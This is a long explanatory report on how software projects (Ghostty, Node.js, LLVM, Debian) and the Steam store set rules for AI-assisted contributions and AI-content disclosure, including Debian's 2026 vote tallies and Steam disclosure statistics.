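In February Hashimoto introduced vouching, using a small tool he also published for other projects. A newcomer to Ghostty first posts a short request, in her own words, about what she wants to change and why. If a maintainer vouches for her, her name goes on a list in a plain text file and she can open pull requests. The system automatically closes pull requests from anyone not on the list. Maintainers can also "denounce" someone, which blocks that person. A project can choose to honour another project's list. The stated reason was that open source used to trust contributors by default, and that AI had made it too easy to produce plausible but poor patches for that to continue.

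Ghostty moved the decision earlier with each policy change. In August 2025, reviewers learned about AI use when they opened a patch, but by February 2026 they could judge the contributor before any patch existed.

### Nineteen thousand lines for Node.js

The contributor in the Node.js case was one of the project's most experienced members, whereas most arguments for these rules are about careless strangers. Node.js runs JavaScript outside web browsers, and many servers depend on it. Matteo Collina, who sits on its technical steering committee, opened a pull request on 22 January 2026 for a virtual file system, which lets a program treat data in memory as if it were files on a disk. Developers could use it to run tests without touching the disk or to pack a program and its files into one executable.

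Collina had built the feature with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, over the Christmas holidays, and he disclosed this from the start. He also wrote in his pull request, *Virtual File System for Node.js* (mcollina, 2026), that he had reviewed all the changes himself. The feature had to intercept existing functions in more than 160 places, and he thought nobody had attempted it before because the work was so tedious. He declined to split the patch because reviewers could only judge the design by seeing the parts work together. By 23 March, the patch had 11,202 changed lines of tests, 9,234 of program code and 1,281 of documentation.

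Fedor Indutny, a long-standing contributor who had once started a breakaway version of Node.js, objected. *The DCO Debate* (2026), from Collina's own newsletter, Adventures in Nodeland, sets out his argument. Like Berrangé at QEMU, Indutny doubted that contributors can certify their right to submit a model's output. He added that calling the model a tool doesn't help, since copying files with a command is also using a tool. Indutny then started *No AI code in Node.js Core*, a petition for the steering committee to vote against allowing AI-assisted development. Its online page showed 167 signatures. The signatories considered the legal question only a small part of the problem. They also objected to how companies obtain training data, feared that contributors would understand the core less well, and wanted reviewers to be able to reproduce generated code without paying for a subscription.

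Collina replied that he had chosen the architecture, fixed the agent's mistakes and could explain what every part did. He wrote that his grandmother made pasta with a machine and nobody doubted that the pasta was hers. The OpenJS Foundation, the legal home of Node.js, consulted its lawyers and found no conflict between AI assistance and the DCO.

InfoQ reported that the steering committee was due to vote on the question (*NodeJS Proposes Built-In Virtual File System, Sparking Debate Over AI-Generated Contributions*, 2026), but no vote seems to have taken place. Rafael Gonzaga, another committee member, had proposed guidelines in early March that allowed AI tools, and Indutny's formal objection held them up. After Indutny had not answered for more than two weeks, the committee treated the objection as lapsed, according to its minutes for 27 May (Node.js, 2026). Gonzaga dismissed it two days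 later in the pull request *doc* (RafaelGSS, 2026). The petition therefore failed on procedural grounds, without a decision on its merits.

The code was added to Node.js in stages. On 30 April, Collina (2026) submitted a reduced version in *vfs*, with no connections to the rest of Node.js and the trailer "Assisted-by: Claude-Opus4.7". In *Node.js Technical Steering Committee (TSC) Meeting 2026-05-06*, du Hamel (2026) noted that Collina told the committee it would wait for the AI guidelines. But version 26.4.0 shipped with the module on 24 June, and the guidelines were still unmerged in July. Node.js' *Virtual File System*, the documentation for version 26.14.0, covers many of the connections that Collina had taken out, including loading modules and bundling files into an executable. The feature is still experimental, and users have to turn it on with a flag.

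### What an understanding test misses

Collina would pass any reasonable test of understanding. He proposed four questions for such a test: whether the contributor knows what the code does, can explain the design, can respond to feedback without asking the AI again, and could maintain the code a year from now. Similarly, under the guidelines Node.js was considering, a contributor who is asked why a change is an improvement may never answer, "I'm not sure. The AI did it."

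The patch passed but still had faults. Joyee Cheung, another maintainer, pointed out on the first day that the design seemed to overlook requirements that contributors had collected from users four years earlier. A later review listed problems under ten headings. The critical one was that the new code intercepted file operations before Node.js had checked its permission settings, so a program could get around them. Node.js maintainers recorded this for follow-up. Hand-written patches have such faults too, and review exists to find them, but the episode shows that an author can read every line, understand the design and still miss a security hole.

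LLVM's understanding test also doesn't address the reviewers' burden. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful reading, the 9,234 lines of program code take about 23 hours, and the whole patch takes about 54. Each reviewer who wants to understand the patch as well as Collina does has to spend that time again. LLVM's golden rule handles this better, because a useful feature might justify 54 hours of reading but a trivial one could not, however well its author understood it.

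Many Node.js users seem to have drawn the same distinction. Node Weekly (2026) found that comments on Reddit largely supported AI use but opposed patches of more than 10,000 lines. *Trip report* (Wu and Cheung, 2026) describes an April meeting in London where developers discussed requiring a short design document and a maintainer's agreement before anyone sends a large patch. Node.js has since written a policy on large pull requests, with a threshold of 5,000 lines of net change, and gives reviewer fatigue as a reason. The threshold applies whether or not AI wrote the code. Collina's reduced version was more than 5,000 lines long when he first sent it.

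Indutny made a better argument about trust than the one in the petition. He wrote on Hacker News that generated code looks believable, so accepting it without understanding all its implications is very risky. He added that reputation affects how closely people review a patch, and that contributors with long tenure and deep knowledge are less likely to submit a careless one. This favours Collina, who has both. The danger is that reviewers may relax with a trusted colleague just when he has produced more code than anyone can read closely.

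### Answers that a model can supply

Asking contributors questions about a patch was a good test of understanding when they had to know the answers themselves. Now they can paste the questions into a chatbot. Zig's maintainers caught people doing this because the models repeated their own mistakes, but current models make fewer mistakes and can usually explain a short fix correctly. In a written exchange that lasts days, a reviewer can't tell whether the contributor knew the reason or looked it up. Ghostty requires contributors to explain their changes without AI, which is a fair definition of understanding, but nobody can check it in a pull request.

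Defenders of the test can reply that if the answers are right, the reviewer has learned what she needed to know about the code, and it matters less where the answers came from. That is true of a single patch, but not of the test's other purpose, which is to find people who can later review and maintain the project. LLVM's policy makes this point when it says that passing feedback to an LLM "doesn't help anyone grow".

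A short call would be a much stronger test, since few people can relay a model's explanation convincingly while talking. But it would take more time than most small patches are worth, and it would put off people who speak English badly or dislike calls. A project could sensibly keep calls for contributors who are about to receive new powers, such as the right to commit code. For everyone else, the test is mainly useful in the same way as Rust's disclosure question, because honest people learn what the project expects and maintainers have a reason to close a patch when its author plainly can't discuss it.

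Node.js changed its moderation rules in this direction. Moderators used to close posts "believed to be LLM-generated" and ask the author to stop using an LLM. Now they close posts that violate the AI policy, so they can act on what the author did without guessing how the post was written.

### The cost of vouching to newcomers

Vouching instead addresses the problem by making a person's standing depend on more than one conversation. The obvious objection is that newcomers have no standing. Strangers have traditionally shown their ability through a first patch, but Ghostty closes that patch unread if they haven't asked permission.

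Hashimoto's version requires a newcomer to write only a few sentences about her plans, which is less work than Rust's search for a willing reviewer and far more welcoming than Zig's ban. She may benefit, because she learns before writing any code whether the maintainers want the change. Many projects have always preferred to discuss large changes first.

The low bar also limits what vouching can achieve. A model can write a modest, well-phrased request as easily as a patch, so maintainers are again judging text. But requests are short, so fifty of them take much less time to read than fifty patches. The list also gives the decision some lasting effect, because contributors who abuse their place lose it.

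Shared lists are more worrying because, if several projects honour each other's denunciations, one maintainer's hasty decision can shut a person out of all of them, and she may never learn why. Shared approvals carry a milder risk, since a person who is careful in one codebase may not know enough to work well in another. Nobody, including Ghostty, appears to have published figures on how many newcomers gave up at this stage or whether those who got through sent better patches. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether vouching filters out careless people or just impatient ones.

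### Copying that understanding can't detect

Even a good explanation or reputation doesn't show where code came from, so judging the contributor does almost nothing to prevent accidental copying. Bonzini saw the same weakness in careful oversight at QEMU.

LLVM handles copyright separately and leaves the responsibility with the contributor. Regenerating protected code with an AI tool doesn't remove the copyright, and maintainers will delete offending code if they find it. The policy says that having the right to contribute code typically means that the contributor, her employer or her collaborators hold the copyright. That fits poorly with the US Copyright Office's position, under which nobody holds copyright in much of what an agent writes. Whether the policy excludes such code depends on the word "typically", and LLVM's maintainers evidently don't read the sentence as a ban.

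The OpenJS Foundation's *Policy on Use of AI Coding Assistants* likewise makes each submitter responsible, however much AI they used. Collina's newsletter cites an argument from Red Hat's lawyers that companies once feared contributors would slip copyrighted code into open-source projects, and those fears mostly proved unfounded. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, because those contributors generally knew when they were copying, while someone who uses a model may not.

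Unlike QEMU's volunteers, Node.js has the backing of a foundation that has taken legal advice and accepted the risk. For such a project, it may be enough to require that contributors understand the code they submit and take responsibility for it. Indutny would still object, because he holds that generated code can't count as open source when it doesn't credit the people whose work trained the model.

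### The example patch under both rules

The author of the example patch does well under these policies, because she understands the code and tests.

| Question | LLVM | Ghostty |
|---|---|---|
| Must she disclose the AI use? | Yes, because the agent's share is substantial | Yes, with the tool's name and the extent |
| Does autocompletion count? | Only as part of a substantial share | Yes, by the wording |
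| What must she be able to do? | Answer reviewers' questions | Explain the changes without AI |
| Which bugs may she fix this way? | Any not labelled "good first issue" | Only accepted issues |
| What if she is new? | Start with small changes | Ask a maintainer to vouch for her first |

At LLVM, the model-drafted description is a minor weakness. The policy strongly recommends that people write their own and use tools only for translation or copy-editing, but doesn't require it. Her notes would probably make a better description than the model's draft, and writing it herself would give the reviewer some early evidence that she knows what she changed. The golden rule applies mostly to the 120 lines of tests. If three short tests cover the bug, a reviewer could fairly ask her to drop the rest.

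At Ghostty, the outcome depends on the order in which she does things. If she found the bug herself and sent the patch at once, the system would close it before anyone assessed how well she understood it. If she had first reported the bug, waited for a maintainer to accept the issue and obtained a vouch, the same 160 lines would go to review. She would also have to run the program and confirm the fix by hand, since the agent's tests don't replace her own testing.

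## Debian: a vote among eight policies

A few maintainers wrote the rules at LLVM and Ghostty, but Debian, the Linux distribution, decided its AI policy by general resolution, a ballot open to all 1,045 of its developers. In August 2026, 425 of them ranked eight proposed policies. A complete ban came last. The winning text adds hardly any new rules and lets each contributor decide whether to disclose AI use.

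### The draft of February 2026

Lucas Nussbaum, a former Debian project leader, opened the debate on 18 February with *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026), a draft based partly on policies from Fedora and the Linux Foundation. It allowed contributions that a model had written in part or in full, on seven conditions. Contributors would answer for everything they sent, check the licence of any third-party code in a model's output, and ask before sending changes in bulk. They would also have to keep private material, such as security reports under embargo, out of AI tools. Nussbaum said when he posted the draft that an AI tool had suggested the condition on private material.

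The draft asked for disclosure when "a significant portion" of a contribution came from a tool "without manual modification". A contributor could have avoided disclosure by changing a few words. The version on the ballot covers work "generated or substantially assisted by a tool", so light editing no longer removes the duty to disclose.

Harlan Lieberman-Berg, another developer, asked Nussbaum not to call a vote yet. Free software projects were still arguing about the subject, and he thought a vote would be divisive, "even schismatic". Nussbaum (2026) replied that many members had tried AI tools, found them useful and were probably already using them for Debian. He said they admitted it only in private because some opponents attacked anyone who said so in public. He wanted a compromise that let these people talk openly and let others limit their exposure to AI, and he did not want anyone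 to quit over it.

Other developers thought the draft conceded too much. Matthew Vernon replied that it played down the ethical problems. He said AI companies had overloaded websites with their scrapers, ignored licences and drawn away the visitors who used to become contributors. He suspected they were making people dependent on cheap tools before raising the price. He wanted Debian to take a clear stand against generative AI and urge other projects to do the same.

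Thorsten Glaser (2026) resubmitted a stricter proposal he first made in 2025. It would have treated anything a model generated as no freer than the model itself. Debian keeps software that doesn't meet its definition of free software out of its main archive, so the proposal would have kept out code from a proprietary model. A developer who signs as Ansgar (2026) pointed out that the proposal would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and LLVM, along with everything that depends on them, and asked what the plan was for that.

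In March Simon Richter (2026) argued that a person can only supervise a model properly if she could do the task herself and can repeatedly judge the result. Some of Debian's AI users can do this, but in his view their responsible use was "not a policy", and the project can't assume the same of everyone who wants to contribute. So Debian would have to vet people more strictly before giving them upload rights, which makes it harder to join, or require a second developer to approve each contribution, which uses up the time that AI saved, "at least until people start forming circles of mutual approval".

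Richter's point matters more at Debian than it would at LLVM, because a Debian developer with upload rights can often put a change into the distribution without waiting for a reviewer's questions.

The discussion ended without a vote. Matthias Geiger reopened the subject on 22 July by proposing a ban he had prepared with Jesse Rhodes, according to Linuxiac's *Debian Developers Debate Ban on AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). Other developers responded with their own proposals, including a revised version of Nussbaum's, and voting on all eight opened on 15 August.

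### Where the eight options draw the line

Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the full texts of the eight policies. Two ban AI use, three discourage it without forbidding it in general, two accept it on conditions, and one sets no special rules.

| Option | Where it draws the line | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban through the Social Contract | No use of AI, or help from it, in direct contributions | None, since it bans the use |
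| 7. Debian is created by humans | No AI output in direct contributions | None, since it bans the output |
| 3. Reject LLMs as far as practical | Asks people to avoid LLMs, and forbids them for messages to other people | Compulsory for any use |
| 8. Avoid LLMs because of the climate | Asks people to avoid LLMs where practical | Appreciated |
| 6. A cautious approach | Asks people to avoid AI where practical | Encouraged |
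| 2. Allow with conditions | Allows AI work that meets the conditions | Expected for "a significant portion" |
| 4. Accept AI contributions | Allows AI work that the submitter can explain and defend | Expected, with the submitter judging small cases |
| 5. Responsible use | Applies the same standards to all work | Encouraged |

Direct contributions are work made for Debian itself, such as its tools, its documentation, and the packaging that lets users install outside programs. No option would have forced Debian to drop outside programs whose authors used AI. Even option 3, which calls the owners of the technology "horrible people and companies", states that a complete ban is impractical because so many of those programs contain AI output.

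Option 3's sharpest distinction is between prose and code. Contributors would have had to write bug reports, list messages and blog posts without any help from an LLM, or face "swift and proportionate disciplinary action". They could still have used one for code if they disclosed it and the package's maintainer had not banned it. This would have protected readers from chatbot prose but done less for the reviewer of a long generated patch.

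The phrase "a significant portion" in Nussbaum's option 2 is as vague as LLVM's "substantial amounts". Option 4, by Pierre-Elliott Bécue, addresses the smallest cases more frankly. Bécue notes that people may use tab-completion in Copilot without realising that a generative model is behind it. Debian would therefore "trust submitters to assess when this rule applies", and they should add a label when in doubt. Only the submitter knows what her editor suggested, which is a reason to let her decide, even though self-assessment sounds weak.

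Under Marc Haber's option 5, Debian "neither endorses nor prohibits" generative AI. The option requires contributors to understand, review and test model output, and it encourages them to disclose AI use but does "not require them to do so". Its only firm limits are that nobody may give private data to an outside AI service without authorisation and that people should discuss mass changes beforehand.

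### Banning the output or banning the use

The two bans forbid different things. Under option 1, Debian would have refused work "written with the use or assistance of" LLMs. A contributor who asked a chatbot why her build failed and then typed the correction herself would have broken that rule, or come close. Gard Spreemann's option 7 disallows "the output of generative AI as direct contributions" but lets people use AI to explore, research, analyse and criticise.

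Spreemann draws the line there because of who does the extra work. A contributor who asks a model to explain some code has to check the explanation herself and deal with the consequences if it's wrong, but if she sends the model's code to Debian, reviewers and users take on part of that burden. He also notes that Debian is strict about what goes into the distribution but has rarely told people which tools to use. Copyright gives some support for the same line, since an explanation that stays on her screen puts nobody else's code into Debian.

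The distinction between assisted and generated work doesn't address objections to AI companies themselves. A question to a chatbot uses electricity and rewards the company that trained the model, whether or not the answer ends up in a package. Option 1 or option 8 therefore better suits someone who shares Vernon's view of the industry.

A ban on output also needs to cover output that a person has reworked. GCC's policy does this with the phrase "derived from" and Rust's with "originally created". Option 7 has no such phrase, although Spreemann names those two policies as his inspiration. The Debian developer Wouter Verhelst, in grep.be's *Programming and GR 2026 002* (2026), concluded that someone could have an LLM do a job, then write their own "clean-room" version and submit that. In a true clean room, the person who writes the new version has never seen the original. Still, his reading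 follows from the text, and it would have left Debian to decide how much retyping turns a model's output into a person's work.

The text is strict in other places. It defines generative AI by its output, the kind of content people ordinarily produce and consume, and it covers bug reports and messages as well as code. By that wording, a bug report that someone wrote in Portuguese and a model translated into English is AI output. The option has no exception for translation, trivial changes or autocompletion, all of which Rust permits with disclosure.

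### The arguments for and against

Geiger's case for option 1 includes a complaint specific to Debian. He argues that because every source package is different and packaging conventions have changed many times, a model trained on all of them will produce a package that mixes rules from different decades, with settings that don't work and "imaginary copyright" notices. An expert might get some use out of it, but a newcomer wouldn't know how to repair it. Geiger gives no examples from Debian's archive. The complaint is weaker against a coding agent that can build the package and fix what fails, though a build won't expose an invented copyright notice.

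Geiger also writes that AI scrapers had made parts of Debian's infrastructure unreachable, and that administrators had to add checks that burden every visitor. So the technology burdened Debian's volunteers before anyone sent a generated patch. Holger Levsen's option 8 condemns LLM use, but "not LLM users", on climate grounds. It is only a position statement, so it forbids nothing.

Some people who voted to allow AI also dislike it. In *Debian's General Resolution on AI and LLM* (2026), Raphaël Hertzog, a developer since 1998, wrote that he would make LLMs disappear if he had a magic wand. But he expected the next generation to learn computing with their help, and some current members would probably stop contributing under a ban. He also doubted that a statement from Debian would influence any government's policy on data centres. Verhelst considered the industry's current state disastrous,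 but he found in his own experiments that LLMs can make a programmer more productive in some niches. He didn't want a rule that assumed the harms would be permanent, and he felt closest to option 8.

Joey Hess, who left the project twelve years ago, raised an unusual objection in a post on joeyh.name. He recalls that Debian packages once needed long build files full of boilerplate, which people copied from one another. He found this so tedious that he wrote debhelper, a set of tools that cut almost all the boilerplate. With an LLM, he says, he might have just generated the files. He fears that members will now automate Debian's pointless rules instead of abolishing them, and come to depend on proprietary software to do it.

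None of the eight options addresses this, because a contributor can fully understand her boilerplate and still have no reason to remove it. Hess's own example partly weakens the argument, since the last three unnecessary lines remained after debhelper, long before LLMs, because of a legalistic reading of a policy document.

### How Debian counted the votes

Debian's voters rank the options, and an option wins if it beats each of the others in a head-to-head comparison of those rankings. This is the Condorcet method. It suits a ballot with several similar texts because people who like both option 2 and option 5 can rank both highly instead of splitting their support.

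Each option must first beat "none of the above". Most need only a simple majority, but option 1 would have amended the Social Contract, Debian's founding promises to its users, so it needed three votes in favor for every one against. At least 49 people must also prefer an option to "none of the above", and all eight options easily met that requirement. The figures come from Debian's official tally (2026).

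| Option | For and against, compared with "none of the above" | For and against, compared with option 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban through the Social Contract | 144 to 257, failed | 115 to 287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | 267 to 139 | 148 to 203 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | 176 to 230, failed | 127 to 272 |
| 4. Accept AI contributions | 259 to 146 | 115 to 232 |
| 5. Responsible use | 281 to 126 | |
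| 6. A cautious approach | 276 to 133 | 130 to 210 |
| 7. Created by humans | 213 to 192 | 139 to 251 |
| 8. Avoid, because of the climate | 225 to 176 | 154 to 244 |

Of the 401 people who ranked option 1 above or below "none of the above", 301 needed to rank it above. Only 144 did, so it would have failed an ordinary majority too. Option 5 then beat all five remaining rivals. The closest was option 2, which lost by 203 to 148, while the other 74 voters had no preference between the two. Because option 5 beat every rival, Debian did not need its procedure for circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

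Voters preferred option 7, a ban on AI output, to "none of the above" by 213 to 192. If it had been the only proposal and those preferences had stayed the same, Debian would now have that ban. It lost because 251 voters preferred option 5, against 139 who preferred option 7.

### What the ballots show about disclosure and motives

All six options that allowed some AI output also asked for disclosure or welcomed it. More voters preferred option 5, which only encouraged disclosure, to the permissive options that expected it, by 55 votes over option 2 and 117 over option 4.

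That doesn't prove that a majority opposed a duty to disclose, because no two options differed only on disclosure. Option 2 also acknowledged the harms of AI and told contributors to check their tools' terms of service. It beat option 6, which left disclosure voluntary but urged people to avoid AI, by 178 to 173. Voters were evidently weighing several things at once.

Hertzog's ballot shows how little can be inferred from a ranking about the voter's reasons, since an enthusiast who wanted the clearest possible permission could have cast the same ballot. He put options 2 and 4 first because they most clearly allowed AI work while acknowledging the problems with the industry, and he ranked option 5 below options 6 and 8 because it didn't mention those problems. His ballot therefore counted for option 2 over option 5, although his published reasons don't mention disclosure. It also counted for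 option 5 over option 7.

After the count, Nussbaum described the community as split 64 to 36 between the winner and the most popular ban. Ludditus' hostile blog post *Will Debian succumb to the idiocy of its people?* (2026) quotes him. The percentages match the 251 and 139 votes in the contest between options 5 and 7, so they accurately summarize how people ranked those two texts. But the 64 percent includes Hertzog, who would abolish LLMs if he could. The vote was secret, and few people explained their votes as he did.

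The lists of sponsors are also a poor guide to opinion, since people sometimes second a proposal because they think voters should have the choice. Bécue, who wrote option 4, also seconded the ban, and Andreas Tille seconded both Nussbaum's text and Levsen's.

### A resignation and what came after

Antoine Le Gonidec, who had seconded options 1, 3, 7 and 8, asked to leave Debian the morning after voting closed. *Antoine Le Gonidec* (2026), Debian's public record of his request, shows that Bécue approved his move to emeritus status, for retired members, within five hours. Le Gonidec wrote to the project that the "most pro-LLM of all options" had won and that this told him all he needed to know about his former colleagues. He regards AI as "fascist-backed technology", so he considered a neutral stance "active collaboration". He didn't expect anyone to follow him.

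People who see AI as a political evil regard a neutral rule as a decision in its favour, and no disclosure duty or understanding test would have changed that. Nussbaum had hoped in February that nobody would quit, but by August some people would probably have left whichever way the vote went. Haber said much the same about his own winning text. According to Slashdot's *Debian Decides*, he called the vote a "mess", regretted the loss of contributors, thought it too early for a final decision, and proposed to look at the matter again "in two years or so".

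Nussbaum also regretted that the winning text omits the environment, scraping and the health of free software communities, and he wrote that Debian now had to accommodate a "very large minority" that wanted to ban or discourage AI. Another participant suggested that the next discussion should separate models that run on a person's own computer from those in a company's data centre, since users have more control over local models.

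Hertzog had asked for a further statement that maintainers and teams may refuse AI-assisted work in their own parts of Debian. Option 6 explicitly allowed this, but option 5 doesn't mention it. No such statement appears to have followed, and Debian does not seem to have held another vote on AI by early December. Maintainers can presumably still refuse such work as part of ordinary review, but the resolution doesn't explicitly support them.

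The resolution has changed little in daily practice. Pogorelec observes that a reviewer still has only the patch as evidence. Debian requires a clear licence for everything in its archive but has declined to say whether a model's output can have one, so each package uploader must decide alone.

### The example patch under three of the options

Suppose that the bug is in lintian, Debian's own program for checking packages, so that the patch is a direct contribution.

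Under option 5, the rule now in force, the contributor may submit all 160 lines. She already understands them, as the rule requires, but must also review and test them. She doesn't have to tell reviewers about the agent. The hardest clause for her to satisfy bars content whose legal status contributors "cannot reasonably justify". Nobody can be certain that none of the agent's 15 unchanged lines of program code derive from another project, and the rule doesn't define how much certainty is reasonable, so she has to decide. If the bug had been a security hole under embargo, she would have needed permission to give it to an agent that runs on an outside company's servers.

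Option 2 would also have allowed the patch, but she should have disclosed the tool. The agent wrote the first version of all the code and tests, so a significant portion is "generated or substantially assisted" on any sensible count. Under the February wording, she might have argued otherwise if she had sent the fix without its tests, because she had left only 15 of its 40 lines unchanged. The ballot version would have let her choose the form of the notice, as long as its audience could see it clearly. She would also have had to check the agent's terms of service for conflicts with free distribution.

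Option 7 would have excluded the 120 lines of tests and the 15 unchanged lines of code, which are clearly AI output. It would also have excluded the description, because the option covers messages and a model drafted it, but she could have posted her notes. Whether it would have allowed the 25 lines she rewrote is unclear. She replaced the agent's wording by hand, which suggests that the lines are hers, but she worked from its version, and the option's text doesn't address derivation. If she had closed the agent's version and written the fix and a few tests herself, the option would probably have allowed the patch, and she would not have had to mention the agent.

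## Steam and the Indie Game Awards: AI in video games

Unlike Debian's developers, who were deciding what to accept from one another, a game store has to consider customers, who never see the code and want to know what they are buying. Steam, run by the American company Valve, is the largest store for PC games. Lee (2026) reports in *Valve Responds to Developers Fearing AI Slop and Clones* that it recently peaked at 43.5 million people online at once. Since January 2024 Valve has asked developers to disclose AI-generated content, and each game's store page shows much of what its developers disclose. The Indie Game Awards, a small annual prize, instead excludes any game whose developers used generative AI.

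### The form of January 2024

Valve introduced disclosure when it relaxed its policy on games with AI content. It had been cautious about such games, and said its reviews reflected current copyright law, not its own opinion. According to PC Gamer's *Valve updates its Steam policy on AI*, the company then spent some months talking to developers and announced changes that would let it release "the vast majority of games that use" AI.

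Developers fill in a survey before Valve reviews a game. One part produces age ratings, another covers violence and sex, and the new part covers generative AI. According to Valve's documentation for the form, *Content Survey*, the AI part separated content made before release from content made during play.

Valve defined "pre-generated" content as "any kind of content (art/code/sound/etc)" that developers had created with the help of AI tools. "With the help of" is as broad as "assistance" in Gentoo's ban, so read literally, the definition required studios to disclose their programmers' use of AI autocompletion. Valve reviews such content as it would any other. Developers promise in their contract with Valve that a game contains nothing illegal or infringing, so they are responsible for anything a model copied, as is the person who signs off a kernel patch.

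"Live-generated" content is whatever a model produces during play, such as a character's replies to whatever the player types. Valve can't inspect it in advance, so developers must describe the guardrails that will stop the model from producing illegal material. Valve refuses games that generate adult-only sexual content live because it considers the risks to customers and the legal risks too great. Players can report illegal output through a button in the Steam overlay, a panel that opens on top of a running game.

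### From how a game was made to what players see

In mid-January 2026 GameDiscoverCo, which analyses the games market, posted a screenshot of Valve's rewritten form. Valve acknowledged that many development environments have AI tools built in, and wrote that efficiency gains from them were "not the focus of this section". *Steam's New AI Policy Separates AI-Generated Content From 'AI Powered Tools'* (Rasidi, 2026) reproduces the paragraph that limits the section to AI content that "ships with your game, and is consumed by players". The examples are artwork, sound, narrative and localization (translation and adaptation for other countries).

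Developers still answer yes or no to whether they used generative AI to make content for the game, its store page, community assets or marketing materials. GosuGamers' *Steam revises AI policy while keeping generative content disclosure intact* quotes the question in full. A separate question covers content or code that a model generates during gameplay, and Valve warns that it will remove games without adequate guardrails.

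In 2024 Valve's disclosure form asked developers how they had made the game, and since 2026 it has asked about AI content that reaches the player. PCGamesN's *Valve's new Steam AI disclosure cares about what you actually see* calls the change a clarification, not an overhaul. That may be true of Valve's practice, since it could hardly have checked who used autocompletion, but the new wording sets a different test.

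The new test settles several cases that the old one left unclear. PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form* lists some that its writer Tyler Wilde had raised: a Photoshop fill tool used on concept art that the public never sees, a few code snippets from Claude, and a marketing spreadsheet made with ChatGPT. A LinkedIn user asked about using a model to gauge the general mood of customer reviews. None of these uses puts AI content in front of players, so developers don't have to disclose them.

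Valve's test is strict about translation and small amounts of generated content. Rust accepts machine translation from contributors if they disclose it, and the EU's duty to mark AI output exempts it, but Valve lists localization alongside art and music as content to disclose. A studio that made everything by hand and then had a model translate the dialogue into Polish should disclose that. This makes sense for a buyer who plays in Polish, because all the dialogue she reads will be machine-translated. The form also has no minimum, so a game with one generated icon gets the same yes as a game made entirely of generated art, and buyers can tell them apart only by the developer's description.

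A test based on what reaches the audience does not address objections to how studios work. PCGamesN mentions the backlash against Larian, whose staff had tried AI tools early in the development of its game *Divinity*. Larian then promised not to use them even for concept art. Its critics cared about pictures that no player would have seen, partly because concept art is paid work for artists. Concept art also influences the finished game, so a model's design could survive in a character that an artist later drew by hand. Steam's form does not cover that case, though Rust's rule about who wrote the first version would.

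### Where program code falls

Code ships with a game, but players run it without reading it. Most coverage of the new form treated coding assistants as exempt. VGC's *Valve has 'significantly' rewritten Steam's rules* reported that code helpers need no disclosure, while PC Gamer qualified the claim with "presumably". The phrase "code helpers" comes from GameDiscoverCo's summary, not Valve's paragraph. Valve's list of examples omits code but ends in "etc.", and its phrase "not the focus" is weaker than an exemption.

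Valve's documentation added to the doubt because in March 2026 it still had the 2024 wording, which listed code. By November it matched the form, according to The Dispute Index's *Tim Sweeney criticizes Steam's AI disclosure labels for games* (2026). Valve's *Review Process*, a guide for developers, says customers like to know "what parts of the game were created by AI", which could include code. But "consumed by players" is hard to apply to source code, and the European Commission excluded code from its marking duty for a similar reason. A developer who uses AI only for code and doesn't declare it is probably within the rules.

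The exclusion covers a lot, because code determines much of what a player experiences. An agent might write a game's rules, the program that lays out its levels and the one that lights each scene. A person could have an agent write all of a game's code, buy ready-made art and music, and truthfully answer no on the form. If buyers mainly want to avoid games made without care, the form misses some of the clearest cases. Text stored in the code is different, because players still read it as dialogue and menu items.

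Code that a model writes during play does count, which is consistent with the rest of the form. Valve cannot test this code before release, and the code can change what the player sees.

### Half of new releases

GamesRadar+ published the newest counts on 1 December 2026 in *Valve doesn't want to talk about it*, using data from SteamDB, a site that tracks the Steam store.

| Year of release | Games released | With an AI disclosure | Share |
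|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 18,409 | 2,215 | 12% |
| 2025 | 21,170 | 4,677 | 22% |
| 2026, to 1 December | 29,554 | 12,311 | 42% |

The monthly figures are higher still. CriticalPixel's *Steam AI Disclosures Hit 49.9% of New Releases* (2026) reports a community analysis of 63,600 releases, in which 49.9 percent of October's games had a disclosure, up from 1.7 percent in January 2024, when the rule was new. GaugeDB's *Steam games with AI disclosures* gives 41.0 percent for 2026 so far, close to SteamDB's figure, and 13.3 percent for all the released games it has checked. An older figure of nearly 8,000 disclosing games in the first half of 2025 still circulates, but SteamDB counts 4,677 for the whole year, so the older figure probably included games released outside those six months.

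All these counts depend on what developers declare. GaugeDB warns that a game without a disclosure may still use AI, and VGC expects the true number to be higher. The trend is still informative because the share nearly doubled even though Valve narrowed the form in January 2026, which should have reduced disclosures. Coding tools are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. *Steam新作の生成AI使用、2026年10月は約半数が開示* (松本, 2026), a Japanese report on the October analysis, lists art as the most common declared use.

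Valve checks the survey answers to a limited extent. On 3 November it told developers that its reviewers look at whether a game properly discloses its AI use. Reviewers can compare the survey with the game, but they can't see whether a person painted a given wall, and they have little time to investigate. VGC's *Steam says it's 'running behind' when reviewing pre-release games* (2026) reports that reviews were taking up to 12 business days instead of the usual three to five.

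### Tim Sweeney and the label's defenders

The best-known critic of the label is Tim Sweeney, chief executive of Epic Games, which makes *Fortnite* and runs a rival store. In November 2025, when Epic's store had no comparable label, he argued that AI tags serve no purpose on game stores because developers will use AI in almost every future game. By June 2026 he was calling the requirement irresponsible. Koselke (2026), in *Epic Games boss calls Steam AI disclosures "really irresponsible of Valve"*, quotes his complaint that developers have to accept a "Scarlet Letter of AI" that makes success much harder. He criticized the label again in October.

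Sweeney's two arguments are hard to reconcile. If every game used AI and carried the label, buyers would learn nothing from it, but it could hardly hurt one game more than another. If the label does hurt some games, buyers must care about the information, which is a reason to keep it. The claim that AI is everywhere was also more persuasive against the 2024 wording, which covered any tool a studio used. Studios can now use AI throughout development without declaring it, as long as none of the output reaches players.

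His argument about fairness is stronger. Some buyers will probably refuse any labelled game without reading the description, so a studio with one machine-translated menu may lose the same customers as someone who generated a game in a weekend. The lost sales are hard to estimate because most releases on Steam find almost no players anyway. GamesRadar+ cites an Alinea Analytics analysis of 11,127 games, demos and add-ons from one month, of which only 1,925 ever had more than ten people playing at once.

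The composer Joris de Man defends the label, arguing that players have a right to know. Mike Bithell, a game developer, called the case for keeping customers less informed "a wild stance". In a GamesIndustry.biz survey that PC Gamer reported after the January change, 88.4 percent of games workers thought Valve should make developers declare any use of generative AI, which is stricter than Valve's current rule and close to the 2024 wording. These workers have a stake in the issue because the tools may replace some of them, but their view undermines Sweeney's claim to speak for developers.

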